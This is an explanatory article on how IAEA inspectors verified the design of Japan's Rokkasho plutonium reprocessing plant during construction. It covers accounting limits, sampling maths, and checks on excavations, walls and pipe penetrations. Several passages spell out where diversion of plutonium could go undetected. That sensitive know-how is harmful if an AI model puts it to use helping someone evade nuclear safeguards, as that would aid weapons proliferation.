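# Design information verification during construction of Japan's Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant

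## Rokkasho and the reason for inspecting a plant before it runs

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant is a factory for separating plutonium and uranium from spent nuclear reactor fuel. Its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), has been building it since 1993 in Aomori Prefecture, in the far north of Japan's main island. JNFL is a consortium of Japanese power utilities and nuclear companies, which want the plutonium for new reactor fuel. But plutonium can also be used in bombs, which Japan has promised by treaty not to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through safeguards: declarations by the state, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections. Their purpose is to detect diversion, the removal of nuclear material from declared peaceful use.

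The IAEA did much of its work at Rokkasho before the plant had any plutonium that could be diverted. While contractors poured concrete and fitted pipes, inspectors walked the site and compared it with the drawings. They wanted to rule out hidden routes for removing plutonium and to get their own instruments into the design. The IAEA calls this comparison design information verification, which means checking on site that a facility matches the state's declaration and continues to match it. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) described safeguards at Rokkasho as the largest challenge the agency had faced.

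Inspections begin during construction because people cannot enter the most important rooms once the plant runs, and because nobody can measure plutonium on this scale precisely enough to notice that one bomb's worth is missing.

### From fuel pond to powder

Fuel comes out of a reactor as assemblies, long bundles of metal tubes packed with ceramic pellets. The pellets are still mostly uranium, with roughly 1% plutonium and a few percent of fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) describes the route this material takes through Rokkasho. Several of the team that wrote it had worked on the IAEA's project there.

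The assemblies wait in a storage pond that holds 3,000 tonnes, nearly four years' supply at the design rate of 800 tonnes a year. From the pond they go to a mechanical cell, where a machine shears them into short pieces. The pieces drop into a rotating dissolver of French design, where hot nitric acid dissolves the fuel out of them. A centrifuge removes the grit, and the clear liquid runs into the input accountancy vessel, where the operator measures its volume and draws a sample. Multiplying the volume by the plutonium concentration in the sample gives the amount of plutonium that has entered the process. Until this point the figure is an estimate, because no accurate method exists for measuring the plutonium inside an intact assembly. Durst and colleagues put such a method first on their list of needs.

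In the next step, solvent extraction, the acid flows against a stream of organic solvent containing 30% tributyl phosphate. Uranium and plutonium move into the solvent while the fission products stay in the acid, and further cycles separate the plutonium from the uranium. This process, known as PUREX, dates from the 1950s. Evaporators then concentrate the plutonium solution, and the operator measures it in a second tank, the output accountancy vessel.

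JNFL mixes some uranium back into this solution, drives off the nitric acid and heats the residue into mixed-oxide (MOX) powder, which is nominally half plutonium. It stores the powder in canisters in a vault until a fuel factory next door can use it. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, as 8 kg. One person could carry that much plutonium in MOX powder, since the powder would weigh less than 20 kg.

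Separate units at the plant turn the fission-product waste into glass, concentrate weaker wastes, and scrub the gases before they leave through a 100-metre stack. Durst and colleagues thought it important for inspectors to monitor many of these side streams, since plutonium could leave the plant in the waste as well as in the product.

The fission products in a dissolver full of spent fuel would quickly give anyone standing beside it a fatal dose, so the process equipment sits in cells, thick-walled rooms that people cannot enter once the plant runs. JNFL commissioned the plant in stages, first with ordinary chemicals, then with natural uranium, and only from 2006 with spent fuel. Until that last stage, an inspector could stand in a cell and follow a pipe from wall to wall. Afterwards, inspectors have to rely on earlier records or on what remote instruments can detect.

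### What a plutonium balance can miss

Safeguards have traditionally leaned on bookkeeping. For a given period, inspectors compare the plutonium that should be in the plant with the plutonium that measurements find there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

With perfect measurements and no diversion, the gap would be zero. In practice, tank measurements, sampling and laboratory analyses always have small errors, so a plant shows a gap even when nothing has been diverted. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too large for error to explain.

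Rokkasho could produce as much as 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, according to *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), a press release from Greenpeace's campaign against the plant. If the year's plutonium balance had a standard error of 1% of that amount, the standard error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors must choose how big a gap should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years without diversion, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above zero, or 132 kg. A diverter who took exactly 132 kg would still go undetected half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. For inspectors to detect a loss with 95% probability, it must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors, for a total of 3.29 standard errors, or 263 kg, enough plutonium for about 33 bombs.

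Durst and colleagues state the IAEA's goal as detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within one month. With a standard error of 80 kg, a loss of 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. An annual balance could reliably detect that loss only if the standard error were no more than 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium that passes through the plant each year.

Size is what breaks the method. Ehinger and Johnson describe an earlier plant at Karlsruhe in Germany that produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year, and the same sum there comes out close to one significant quantity. JNFL's current operating plan, set out in International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), has Rokkasho reaching 3,200 kg a year in fiscal 2030, from 400 tonnes of fuel. (That ratio implies about 6,400 kg at full capacity, so Greenpeace's number is on the high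 side, though not by enough to matter here.)

| Plant and rate | Plutonium per year | Standard error at 1% | Loss that an annual balance catches 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg |
| Rokkasho, plan for fiscal 2030 | 3,200 kg | 32 kg | 105 kg |
| Rokkasho, Greenpeace's upper figure | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |

Calculating the material balance more often helps somewhat. One month's share of 8,000 kg is 667 kg, and 1% of that is just under 7 kg, so a monthly balance would detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg with the same 95% probability. This is still nearly three significant quantities. Each test also has a 5% risk of a false alarm, so the risk of at least one over twelve monthly tests is 46%.

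A diverter could instead take a little each month. Whether the annual accounts would then reveal the loss depends on how the monthly errors are related. If they are independent, they partly cancel, the standard error for the year drops to about 23 kg, and a total loss of 76 kg becomes detectable. If they are all in the same direction, they don't cancel, and the detectable loss goes back to 263 kg.

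Systematic measurement errors do occur. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the IAEA learned that the operator at Karlsruhe was filtering samples before analysing them. Particles of undissolved fuel stayed on the filter, so the laboratory never counted the plutonium in them. The amounts were certainly very small, but this kind of error recurs with every batch, and averaging does not remove it.

Greenpeace built its case on this weakness. Its 2002 release warned that the IAEA would be unable to detect the loss of tens of kilograms a year, even with the faster accounting techniques planned for Rokkasho. It also quoted the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had written in 1995 that the IAEA had not considered whether it might be unable to safeguard large plants, "but neither has it been able to demonstrate that it can." Greenpeace's longer paper, *Planning for failure* (2004),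 describes the safeguards as "incapable of detecting" the diversion of large quantities each year. As a claim about accounting, this looks right and if anything understated, because the calculation gives tens of kilograms when measurement errors are small.

Specialists on the inspectors' side don't dispute the arithmetic, but they disagree with Greenpeace about what follows from it. Durst and colleagues call it well recognized that accounting alone cannot meet the goal, least of all at a large reprocessing plant, and their answer is to add other measures. At Rokkasho these include instruments that track the solution as it moves from tank to tank, cameras and seals, and checks of the design itself.

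These measures shift attention from how much plutonium is missing to how it could have got out. An 80 kg error can hide the loss of 8 kg, but the plutonium still has to pass through some pipe, hatch or doorway, and the level in some tank has to fall. To watch every route, inspectors have to know the building's full layout. If it contains a pipe that the drawings leave out, their sensors may all be in the wrong places to detect the removal, however accurate they are.

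The reply gives no probability of detection for design verification. A plutonium balance has a stated one, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate one for a walk through a cell with a set of drawings. *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) found that the work relies heavily on the inspector's training, knowledge and experience. Greenpeace was right that the IAEA could not meet its goal by measuring plutonium. Whether the full set of safeguards measures can meet it depends on how thoroughly inspectors checked the building while they could still get in.

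### The duty to declare a design early

Inspectors can compare a building with its drawings only if they get the drawings in time. Their right to the drawings originates in Article III.1 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each of these states concludes an agreement with the IAEA based on a model document, INFCIRC/153. Under the agreement, the state must declare a facility's design information to the IAEA, which covers its layout, equipment, material flows and accounting procedures. The IAEA may then send inspectors to verify this information on site.

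The IAEA collects the declaration on a standard questionnaire, which Durst and colleagues summarized in 2009. The state identifies the facility by its general character, purpose, capacity and location. It describes the layout and the form, location and flow of the nuclear material. It also lists the features relevant to material accounting, containment and surveillance, the existing and proposed accounting procedures, and the areas for which the operator will calculate each plutonium balance.

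The Japanese government submits this declaration and is responsible to the IAEA for it, but JNFL, which knows the plant, supplies the content. For most of Rokkasho's construction, the government's science agency and then the science ministry submitted it. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan created after the Fukushima accident, took over in 2013 and also regulates the plant's safety.

The model agreement sets no fixed deadline. States are to provide the design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility, and each state settles the exact time limit with the IAEA in subsidiary arrangements. Ehinger and Johnson recall a time when the questionnaire was due only six months before a plant went into operation. By then the builders had finished and commissioning was probably well advanced, so the operator had to fit any instrument the inspectors asked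 for into completed rooms. Inspectors also had to rely on drawings for anything that ran inside the walls, because they could no longer see it.

The IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State in 1969, was even looser. The plant was already running, and its owner had never filed a design questionnaire. The inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied down the readings.

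In 1992, the year after inspectors had begun to uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA's governing board moved up the date for submitting design information. It called on states to send preliminary information "as soon as the decision to construct" a facility, to authorize its construction or to modify it was taken. In 2009, Durst and colleagues treated this as a requirement on every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. However, the board only "called upon" states to comply, and the new date becomes firmly binding on a state once its subsidiary arrangements include it. Earlier notice still greatly expanded what inspectors could do. They could see foundations before concrete covered them, and could ask for an instrument while the room for it was still being designed.

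### Thirty-three years of construction

The new rule came just in time for Rokkasho. JNFL began construction in 1993 and expected to finish in 1997, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese reprocessing plant delayed by another year* (2020). Durst and colleagues (2007) put the ground-breaking at "circa 1996", but in a sentence about the inspectors' design checks. Durst and colleagues' 2009 workshop reported ten years of these checks at the plant, which would fit the span from 1996 to the first spent fuel in 2006. So 1996 is most likely when inspectors started work on site, about three years after JNFL did.

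Tests with spent fuel from 2006 to 2008 exposed faults in the unit that seals liquid waste in glass, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024) recounts. JNFL had designed this unit itself, while the French company Areva supplied the reprocessing section. Stricter safety rules for fuel-cycle plants took effect in December 2013, after the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. The rules required JNFL to strengthen a plant whose cells had already held spent fuel.

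The Nuclear Regulation Authority approved the revised safety measures in July 2020, but JNFL still needs the regulator's approval for the detailed design and construction plan. That review has run past several planned completion dates. In July 2024 Aomori Prefecture (2024) put the main construction at about 99% complete and the tests with spent fuel at about 96%. A month later JNFL announced its 27th postponement, to fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024) reports that the regulator had been unhappy with the model of the ground beneath the plant that JNFL used in its earthquake calculations, and worried that the project was "schedule-driven".

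March 2027 was still the official completion target in the summer of 2026, but it looked doubtful. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that in May the governor of Aomori, Soichiro Miyashita, said completion "will definitely be delayed", while the government's chief spokesman insisted that the deadline stood. On 8 June JNFL finished explaining its design and construction plan to the regulator, more than half a year late. It then needed another three to four months to prepare an amended application, and it was unclear when the review would end, according to *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026) in the Saitama newspaper 埼玉新聞. By July the government's energy agency had also conceded to the governor that completion might slip. Miyashita asked for a new schedule that JNFL could realistically keep, according to the same newspaper's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026).

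JNFL's operating plan of January 2026 is based on the March 2027 date. Under it, the plant would reprocess its first 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028 and recover 600 kg of plutonium, or 75 significant quantities.

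## Examining the drawings and deciding what to check

Rokkasho contains far more rooms, pipes and tanks than inspectors could measure, so they had to choose which ones to check. They start with what the IAEA calls design information examination, in which they review the state's declaration for consistency and completeness. This review produces an essential equipment list, which names the items the plant needs to do its declared work, and a verification plan, which sets out what inspectors will check and how.

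### What the operator has to disclose

The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2024) for reprocessing plants, in the edition used in the United States, has 39 numbered questions. The US regulator estimates that a company needs 360 hours to answer them, or nine weeks of one person's working time. (Japan answered an earlier edition.)

Most of the questions concern the nuclear material rather than the building. The operator states the plant's capacity and expected throughput, the quantities in each area and the composition of every waste stream, and marks the material's routes on a plan. It also explains how it makes sure that vessels are empty after a clean-out. Question 35 requires a separate sheet for every point where the operator measures or samples nuclear material. Each sheet has 19 entries, including the calibration method and the size of the random and systematic errors, so this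 question probably takes up a good part of the 360 hours.

Inspectors use the same form as their checklist, so they could easily overlook whatever it leaves out. No question covers ventilation, steam or the supply of acid and solvent, although all of these need ducts or pipes that pass through the cell walls. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the IAEA had already learned at Tokai, a smaller Japanese plant that opened in the late 1970s, that it needed information about such systems, along with accurate drawings of cell layouts, equipment and flow routes. They add that process information remained hard to get because companies often regarded it as proprietary.

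Vague answers weaken every later check, as Durst and colleagues stressed in their 2009 workshop report. The United States had once given the IAEA model answers to show states how much detail to provide, but the report noted that these were by then thirty years old. Durst and colleagues estimated that new ones for ten types of facility would cost $100,000.

### From the answers to a plan

The IAEA assigns each plant a facility officer, who examines the declaration and compares it with the agency's other information, including engineering drawings, test data, photographs, and even magazine articles. If something is unclear, the officer sends a question to the national authority, which passes it to the operator.

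A consistency check can be simple. Suppose Rokkasho runs 200 days a year. It would then need machines that can shear and dissolve 4 tonnes a day to process its declared 800 tonnes. If the drawings showed machines sized for 8 tonnes a day, inspectors would want an explanation, because the same machines could process an additional, undeclared 800 tonnes a year. The larger size would not prove bad intent, since engineers like spare capacity.

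This kind of check is less likely to detect a careful deception than a careless one, because if the designers left a pipe out of every drawing, the drawings would still agree with one another.

The officer compiles the essential equipment list from the same material. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) gives as examples the storage ponds, the machines that move and chop spent fuel, the process cells and their equipment, the units that concentrate and convert plutonium and uranium, and the plutonium packaging line. Inspectors use the list to estimate the plant's capacity and, later, to judge whether a change matters. The IAEA regards the plant as usable from when equipment on the list arrives until inspectors have verified that the operator has removed or disabled it. At Rokkasho, that period began years before JNFL sheared the first fuel assembly.

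The list is less useful for finding a secret outlet, because the plant does not need one for its declared work. Inspectors depend on the verification plan to find things that should not be there. The IAEA's internal manual provides for 16 types of activity, which Durst and colleagues reproduce with their two-letter codes. The right-hand column below draws partly on *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009), a short paper from the same workshop.

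| Subject | Activity types and codes | What inspectors want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Siting and general building design (GD); utilities and support systems (UD); containment integrity, meaning penetrations (CS) | How large is the plant? Does it have undeclared rooms, or openings through which material could leave? |
| Process | Process and containment design (CD); essential equipment (EE) | How much could the plant process? |
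| Nuclear material | Flow (MF); location (ML); characteristics (NM) | Where does the material move and collect, and where can inspectors measure it? |
| Operator's work | Measurement system (OM); operating procedures (OP) and records (OR); accounting procedures (AP) and records (AR) | Can inspectors rely on the operator's figures? |
| Plant as a whole | General examination of the design (ED); operating status (OS); validity of the safeguards approach (SG) | Is the plant doing anything undeclared, and do the safeguards still fit it? |

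A penetration is any opening through a wall or floor for a pipe, duct, cable, hatch or instrument. CS is probably the most important code in the table for finding hidden removal routes.

The plan divides the plant's life into eight phases, from before construction to decommissioning, and different activities are useful in each. While contractors are digging the foundations, inspectors have no operating records to read, but they have their best chance to check the general building design. For each phase, the plan specifies the methods, the records inspectors must make and how they must secure those records. Inspectors who have used the plan report to the facility officer, who revises it.

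### Reading the drawings in Tokyo

The IAEA started preparing for Rokkasho in 1987 and set up a project office for it in 1991. From 1988 to 1992, LASCAR, a largely Japanese-funded forum of more than 50 experts, studied how to safeguard large reprocessing plants. It recommended that states supply design information early enough for inspectors to discuss their requirements and work out how many people they would need.

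In the mid-1990s inspectors began reviewing the initial drawings at JNFL's business office in Tokyo. According to Durst and colleagues, JNFL kept the drawings, process schematics and flowsheets on a secured computer inside a protective enclosure. Both the IAEA and the Japan Nuclear Safety Bureau, the national authority at the time, put their seals on it. A seal shows whether someone has opened an enclosure, though it can't prevent them from doing so. The two seals let the Japanese side confirm that nobody had copied the designs between visits, and the inspectors that nobody had swapped them.

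The inspectors mainly checked whether the drawings were consistent with the plant's declared function and capacity. Even at this stage, they also looked for routes someone could use to remove nuclear material, and for places to put cameras, seals and similar devices. They paid particular attention to the spent fuel pond and the head end, where the plant shears and dissolves the fuel.

That choice makes sense because the fuel's plutonium content is only an estimate until the fuel reaches the input accountancy vessel. Better measurements later in the process would therefore not reveal the theft of a basket of sheared fuel.

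The timing of this review is somewhat uncertain. Durst and colleagues write that the IAEA was involved from the earliest stage of conceptual design, and JNFL did start talking to the agency in the late 1980s. But JNFL began construction in 1993, so contractors were probably already at work when inspectors first examined the drawings.

Early access also helped less than LASCAR had hoped. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, largely repeat their joint account of 2009, and in both they say frankly that the IAEA had not yet settled on a safeguards approach, so it could not tell JNFL in detail what it needed. JNFL's contracts made the design difficult to change in any case. Johnson and Ehinger think the lack of a settled approach was to be expected with a new kind of plant, and recommend more intense discussion of the approach at the start. It is hard to see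 what else would have worked, since an inspectorate can make little use of drawings before it knows its own requirements.

Reading the drawings was also a problem. A reprocessing plant has separate electrical, structural, mechanical, instrument and piping drawings, as well as fabrication drawings for its vessels. Many IAEA inspectors had no training in reading these, according to Durst and colleagues, whose workshop included several former inspectors. The workshop's first recommendation was to teach inspectors to read blueprints, at an estimated cost of $100,000 for a year. That seems cheap, since an inspector who cannot follow a piping diagram is unlikely to notice an extra branch in the installed pipe.

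The volume of paper was also a problem, because inspectors had to be able to find a drawing, and their notes on it, years later. The IAEA had software written to store and retrieve design records and verification results electronically. Ehinger and Johnson thought the software was much better than earlier practice but still needed work.

### Handling designs that the owner wants to keep secret

Companies have commercial reasons to guard their designs, and governments have a further reason because detailed drawings of a working plutonium plant would help anyone who wanted to build another. Even when blank, the *Reprocessing Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026) from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is marked "highly confidential", with an instruction to hand it over only if the recipient signs for it.

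Johnson and Ehinger recommend that states give the IAEA as little highly sensitive information as possible. Where inspectors do need it, the documents should stay at the plant, in a controlled area under both IAEA and state seals. At the Rokkasho site, inspectors kept the operator's drawings in locked filing cabinets in their own office, again under joint seal. (Laser scans of the finished cells later raised the same worry.)

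This kind of secrecy makes inspections harder. Bean and colleagues complain that the reference material is often locked away from where inspectors are working. An inspector who finds an unexpected pipe in a basement cell then has to rely on memory or a sketch, or walk back to the office. Durst and colleagues suggested portable computers with the drawings in a protected file. Inspectors could then check the drawings on the spot, but operators would have to accept their designs being carried around the site.

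Johnson and Ehinger point out that inspectors can often verify sensitive features indirectly, either during testing or by verifying the surrounding equipment. For example, if a supplier will not reveal the inside of an evaporator, inspectors can compare the amount of water fed into it during a trial with the amount that comes out as concentrate and condensed vapour. If 1,000 litres go in and only 950 come out, the other 50 have either stayed inside or left by a route the inspectors don't know about. *Use of process monitoring for verifying facility design of large-scale reprocessing plants* summarizes an American project to develop checks based on process data for the new plants of the 1990s. The plan was to collect the data during cold commissioning, the trial runs before radioactive material enters the plant.

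A trial tests only the connections that are open at the time, so the volumes would balance even if there were a branch pipe behind a closed valve. To find removal routes, inspectors therefore do better to trace every pipe that enters or leaves the secret unit and match it to the declaration. They can do without most of the detail inside if they can see all sides of the unit and account for every connection, but if one side stands against a wall, they can't be sure they have found them all. In its 2019 guidance, the IAEA accordingly tells designers to protect proprietary information without creating "blind spots" that limit verification.

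### Ranking what remains

Johnson and Ehinger state that verifying every safeguards-relevant feature of Rokkasho was impossible. According to the IAEA's 2019 guidance, checking an entire plant would take too many inspectors and disrupt the operator too much. So the inspectors at Rokkasho ranked the features by their importance to safeguards. They checked all of the most important ones, smaller shares of the less important ones, and a small random sample of the least important.

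For example, the operator had to calibrate hundreds of tanks by adding known amounts of liquid to learn how the level reading relates to the volume. The IAEA reviewed the design information and decided that slightly fewer than 100 of these tanks mattered for safeguards. It ranked those as well, and inspectors attended more of the work on the higher-ranked tanks.

A feature may rank highly because the plutonium in it is concentrated. To obtain 8 kg of plutonium, a diverter would need some 800 kg of spent fuel at the front of the plant, but less than 20 kg of MOX powder at the far end. A narrow pipe in the plutonium purification section therefore deserves more attention than a wide one carrying dilute waste. A feature's size and position also affect its ranking. The IAEA's guidance highlights tanks that could hold a large inventory, pipes that carry nuclear material, and sampling systems, as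 well as the reagent and ventilation systems that the questionnaire omits.

For the less important features, the IAEA randomly picks a different subset of its possible checks at each visit, so the operator cannot know in advance which parts of the plant inspectors will examine closely.

### How many random checks are enough

How much protection a random sample gives depends on how many things are wrong. A standard approximation for the number of checks is

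n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the total number of items, d is the number that someone has altered, β is the accepted risk of missing all of the altered items, and n is the number inspectors must check.

The formula follows from a short argument. If inspectors check n of N pipe runs, they leave a fraction 1 − n/N unchecked. That fraction is also the probability that one particular altered run escapes them. The probability that d altered runs all escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. (The exact probability is slightly lower, so the formula asks for a few checks too many.)

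Suppose a plant has 1,000 pipe runs and the accepted risk is 5%. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Rokkasho. If ten runs are altered, β^(1/d) is 0.05^(1/10), or 0.741, and inspectors need 1,000 × 0.259, or about 260, checks. If one run is altered, the exponent is 1 and they need 950.

| Altered runs among 1,000 | Checks needed for a 5% risk of missing them all | Chance that 260 checks find at least one |
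|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 26% |
| 2 | 777 | 45% |
| 5 | 451 | 78% |
| 10 | 259 | 95% |
| 50 | 59 | more than 99.9% |

The IAEA often uses sampling for nuclear material in containers, where it works much better than it does for pipes. A diverter needs only one pipe, and can use it again every month, but has to empty many containers. If a store has 1,000 containers with 100 g of plutonium in each, a diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty 80 of them. Inspectors then need to open only 37 to have a 95% chance of finding an empty one.

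The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize an altered run whenever they check one. If they recognize it only 80% of the time, perhaps because they have trouble with the drawings, the number of checks needed when ten runs are altered rises from 259 to 324. If only one run is altered, no number is enough, because even checking all 1,000 runs once would leave a 20% risk of missing it.

How much repeated visits help depends on how inspectors choose which runs to check. If they draw a new random sample of 260 from all thousand runs each time, they need ten visits to have a 95% chance of checking the one altered run. If they skip the runs they have already checked, they can check all thousand in four visits. But this works only if nobody alters a run after inspectors check it, and if they can still get into the cells for the fourth visit.

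Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find a single hidden line, and inspectors have to check all the critical lines. Ranking the runs makes this practical. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 runs are critical because they carry concentrated plutonium or lead out of a cell. Inspectors check all 100, plus a random 233 of the other 900. If ten of those 900 have been altered, this gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total is 333 checks, about a third of the full number. However, inspectors would have only about a one in four chance of finding a single change among the less important runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well they ranked the runs, because a diverter who knew or guessed the classes would put the change in the lowest one.

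Another problem is that the 1,000 runs come from the drawings. Inspectors can check them to find a declared pipe that differs from its drawing, for instance one with an extra branch, but even checking all 1,000 would not cover a separate pipe that the drawings leave out. To find one, inspectors have to search the building itself, going along the walls and floors of the important cells and matching every penetration to a drawing.

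## Checking basements, walls and openings as the building rises

Many of Rokkasho's process buildings have as many as four basement levels. Once contractors have poured the concrete and filled in the ground around it, nobody can see what lies under the lowest floor or behind the outer walls. According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors therefore examined the level of the excavations before the pour to confirm that JNFL was leaving no room for undeclared processing or storage.

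### Checking the hole

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drawings show four basement levels, each 6 metres from floor to floor, on a foundation slab 3 metres thick with half a metre of gravel and levelling concrete under it. The excavation should be 27.5 metres deep. If inspectors find the bottom at 32 metres, 4.5 metres are unaccounted for, which is three-quarters of the height of another basement level. The contractor may have a good reason, such as soft ground that it had to dig out and replace. Inspectors can return before the slab is poured to see whether the contractor fills the extra depth or builds walls in it. After the pour, they would have to drill through the slab to find out.

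Inspectors learn less from the outline of the hole, because contractors always dig wider than the building so they can work on the outside of the walls. A trench leading away from the hole is more interesting, since it could hold a pipe or tunnel to another building.

It is unclear how much of this inspectors saw at Rokkasho, since their regular on-site checks probably began about three years after construction started. Johnson and Ehinger mention early visits but do not date them. For any foundations JNFL had already poured, inspectors would have had to rely on the contractors' own photographs and survey records, which are weaker evidence.

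Even a plant's owner can lose track of what is underground, as happened at Rokkasho without anyone hiding anything. The Japan Times (2017) reported that JNFL had failed to carry out required safety checks in an underground part of the plant for about 14 years. The lapse came to light after about 800 litres of rainwater ran into a building that housed an emergency generator.

### Being there on the right day

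At first, inspectors visited about once every three months. The visits became monthly when contractors started installing pipes and vessels in the process areas.

Concrete work can move too quickly for infrequent inspections to catch each stage. Before a pour, the steel reinforcement stands open between wooden or metal moulds, and the pipes and sleeves that the concrete will cover are still visible. If a section of wall stays in this state for ten days, an inspector who visits every 90 days without knowing the schedule has a one in nine chance of seeing it. Monthly visits raise the chance to one in three. The IAEA's 2019 guidance describes inspectors observing and photographing pours for foundations, walls and ceilings, but they can only do this if someone tells them when to come.

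At Rokkasho, JNFL set up a safeguards coordination team under a responsible manager and lent an expert to IAEA headquarters in Vienna at no cost to the agency. The team and the expert kept inspectors informed about the state of construction and which areas were ready to check. Durst and colleagues call the arrangement a key factor in making the work efficient and a model for later projects.

However, an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming could pour the wall with the extra pipe between visits. There is no sign that JNFL did this, but the possibility means that inspectors need checks that work on finished walls, in addition to what they see during visits.

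JNFL and the IAEA have cooperated in the same way at the MOX fuel factory next door, where JNFL resumed building the main process building in September 2022. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes periodic design checks on site and, since 2023, video meetings every two weeks. In January 2024 a former member of JNFL's team for the factory joined the IAEA as a cost-free expert, and now helps it review the drawings. JNFL also gives the IAEA virtual tours of rooms not yet built, so that the two can agree on where to put instruments. These tours help with planning but can't verify anything, because they show only the design. The industry association JAIF gives fiscal 2027 as the target for completion.

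### Making the dimensions add up

Once the moulds are off, inspectors can first measure the outside of the building and compare its length, width and height with the site plan and construction drawings. For very large structures, they can take satellite position readings from the perimeter and the roof. They also compare the footprint with those of similar plants to get a rough idea of capacity. The site's boundary and layout are much easier to verify at this stage than after construction.

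Inside the building, inspectors measure the rooms and look for ways the process area could extend beyond what the state has declared. According to Durst and colleagues, they pay close attention to hallways, doorways, pipe trenches, basements, sub-basements, mezzanines and upper decks.

The inside and outside measurements then have to agree. Here is an invented example, measured along a straight line through one floor of a building whose outer length is 60.0 metres:

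| Part of the line | Length |
|---|---|
| West outer wall | 1.5 m |
| Room A | 14.2 m |
| Wall between A and B | 1.2 m |
| Room B | 18.0 m |
| Wall between B and C | 1.2 m |
| Room C | 19.1 m |
| East outer wall | 1.5 m |
| **Sum of rooms and walls** | **56.7 m** |
| **Unexplained (60.0 − 56.7)** | **3.3 m** |

Measurement error can't account for this. Even if all eight lengths, including the outer one, were off by 2 cm and none of the errors cancelled out, the total error would be only 16 cm.

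The inspectors measured the room lengths directly, but the wall thicknesses in the table come from the drawings, so they check those next. They can measure a wall's thickness at a doorway or any other opening that goes straight through it. Suppose the wall between B and C turns out to be 4.5 metres thick instead of 1.2. It could be solid, or it could be two 1.2-metre walls with 2.1 metres of space between them. If the building is 20 metres wide and the storey 6 metres high, that space would have a volume of about 250 cubic metres, enough for a row of tanks.

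A gap can have many innocent explanations, such as a ventilation shaft shown on a different set of drawings. A shaft should continue on the floor above or below, so inspectors can look for it there. If they can't check there, they ask the operator to show them the space, and they keep the gap on their list until they have seen inside it or have good evidence that it is solid.

A sum along one line through the building could miss a hidden space in the corner of one floor, so inspectors have to repeat it in both directions on each level. They also have to repeat it vertically, because a false ceiling or a thick floor can conceal height.

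This method is good at finding rooms but cannot detect pipes, because a pipe 10 cm across cast inside a wall 1.5 metres thick does not change any of the dimensions. It also cannot find a chamber beyond the outer walls or below the lowest slab, so inspecting the excavation is important.

### Listing every opening

A diverter can use a pipe inside a wall only if it comes out somewhere. Inspectors can therefore look for the pipe's ends by listing every penetration in the walls and floors of the important cells and asking what each one is for.

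One lesson the IAEA learned at the Tokai plant, according to Ehinger and Johnson, is that inspectors need equipment and databases to keep long-term records of any penetration that someone could use to transfer or control nuclear material. A useful record would identify the wall, the position and size of the opening, what passes through it, where that leads and why the plant needs the opening.

Inspectors then have to compare the list with the drawings in both directions, because checking off the declared openings would not reveal an undeclared one. Comparing totals is not enough either, since a wall with the same number of openings as the drawings, say 40, could still lack one declared opening and have one undeclared opening.

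Inspectors also have to match the openings on both faces of each wall. If a sleeve enters on one side and nothing comes out on the other, it must end or turn inside the concrete. Shielding walls are harder to check because designers often bend or offset the openings to stop radiation from passing straight through.

Builders like to cast spare sleeves into thick walls for possible later use, since drilling holes afterward is slow and expensive. This is a legitimate purpose, but someone planning to divert nuclear material could also label an opening "spare" on the drawing. These openings therefore need to be plugged and listed, as do the openings for the inspectors' own cables.

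Small holes matter because a pipe carrying plutonium solution could run through them. If the solution contains 200 grams of plutonium per litre, 8 kg of plutonium takes up 40 litres. At half a metre per second, that volume would flow through a pipe with a 1 cm bore in about 17 minutes.

The list can also go out of date. The IAEA's guidance suggests checking for new penetrations on later visits, and Rokkasho has had plenty of later work. World Nuclear News' *Regulator confirms safety of Japanese reprocessing plant* describes safety upgrades that include internal flood protection and stronger pipework to withstand earthquakes. Both can involve work on walls that inspectors have already checked.

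### What hand tools can show

From 1996 to 2002, inspectors at Rokkasho used construction tape measures, rulers, laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. Durst and colleagues judge these "reasonably effective" for the early stages, when the inspectors were mostly interested in large architectural features. From 2002 the inspectors also had a three-dimensional laser scanner, which became much more important once the cells filled with pipes.

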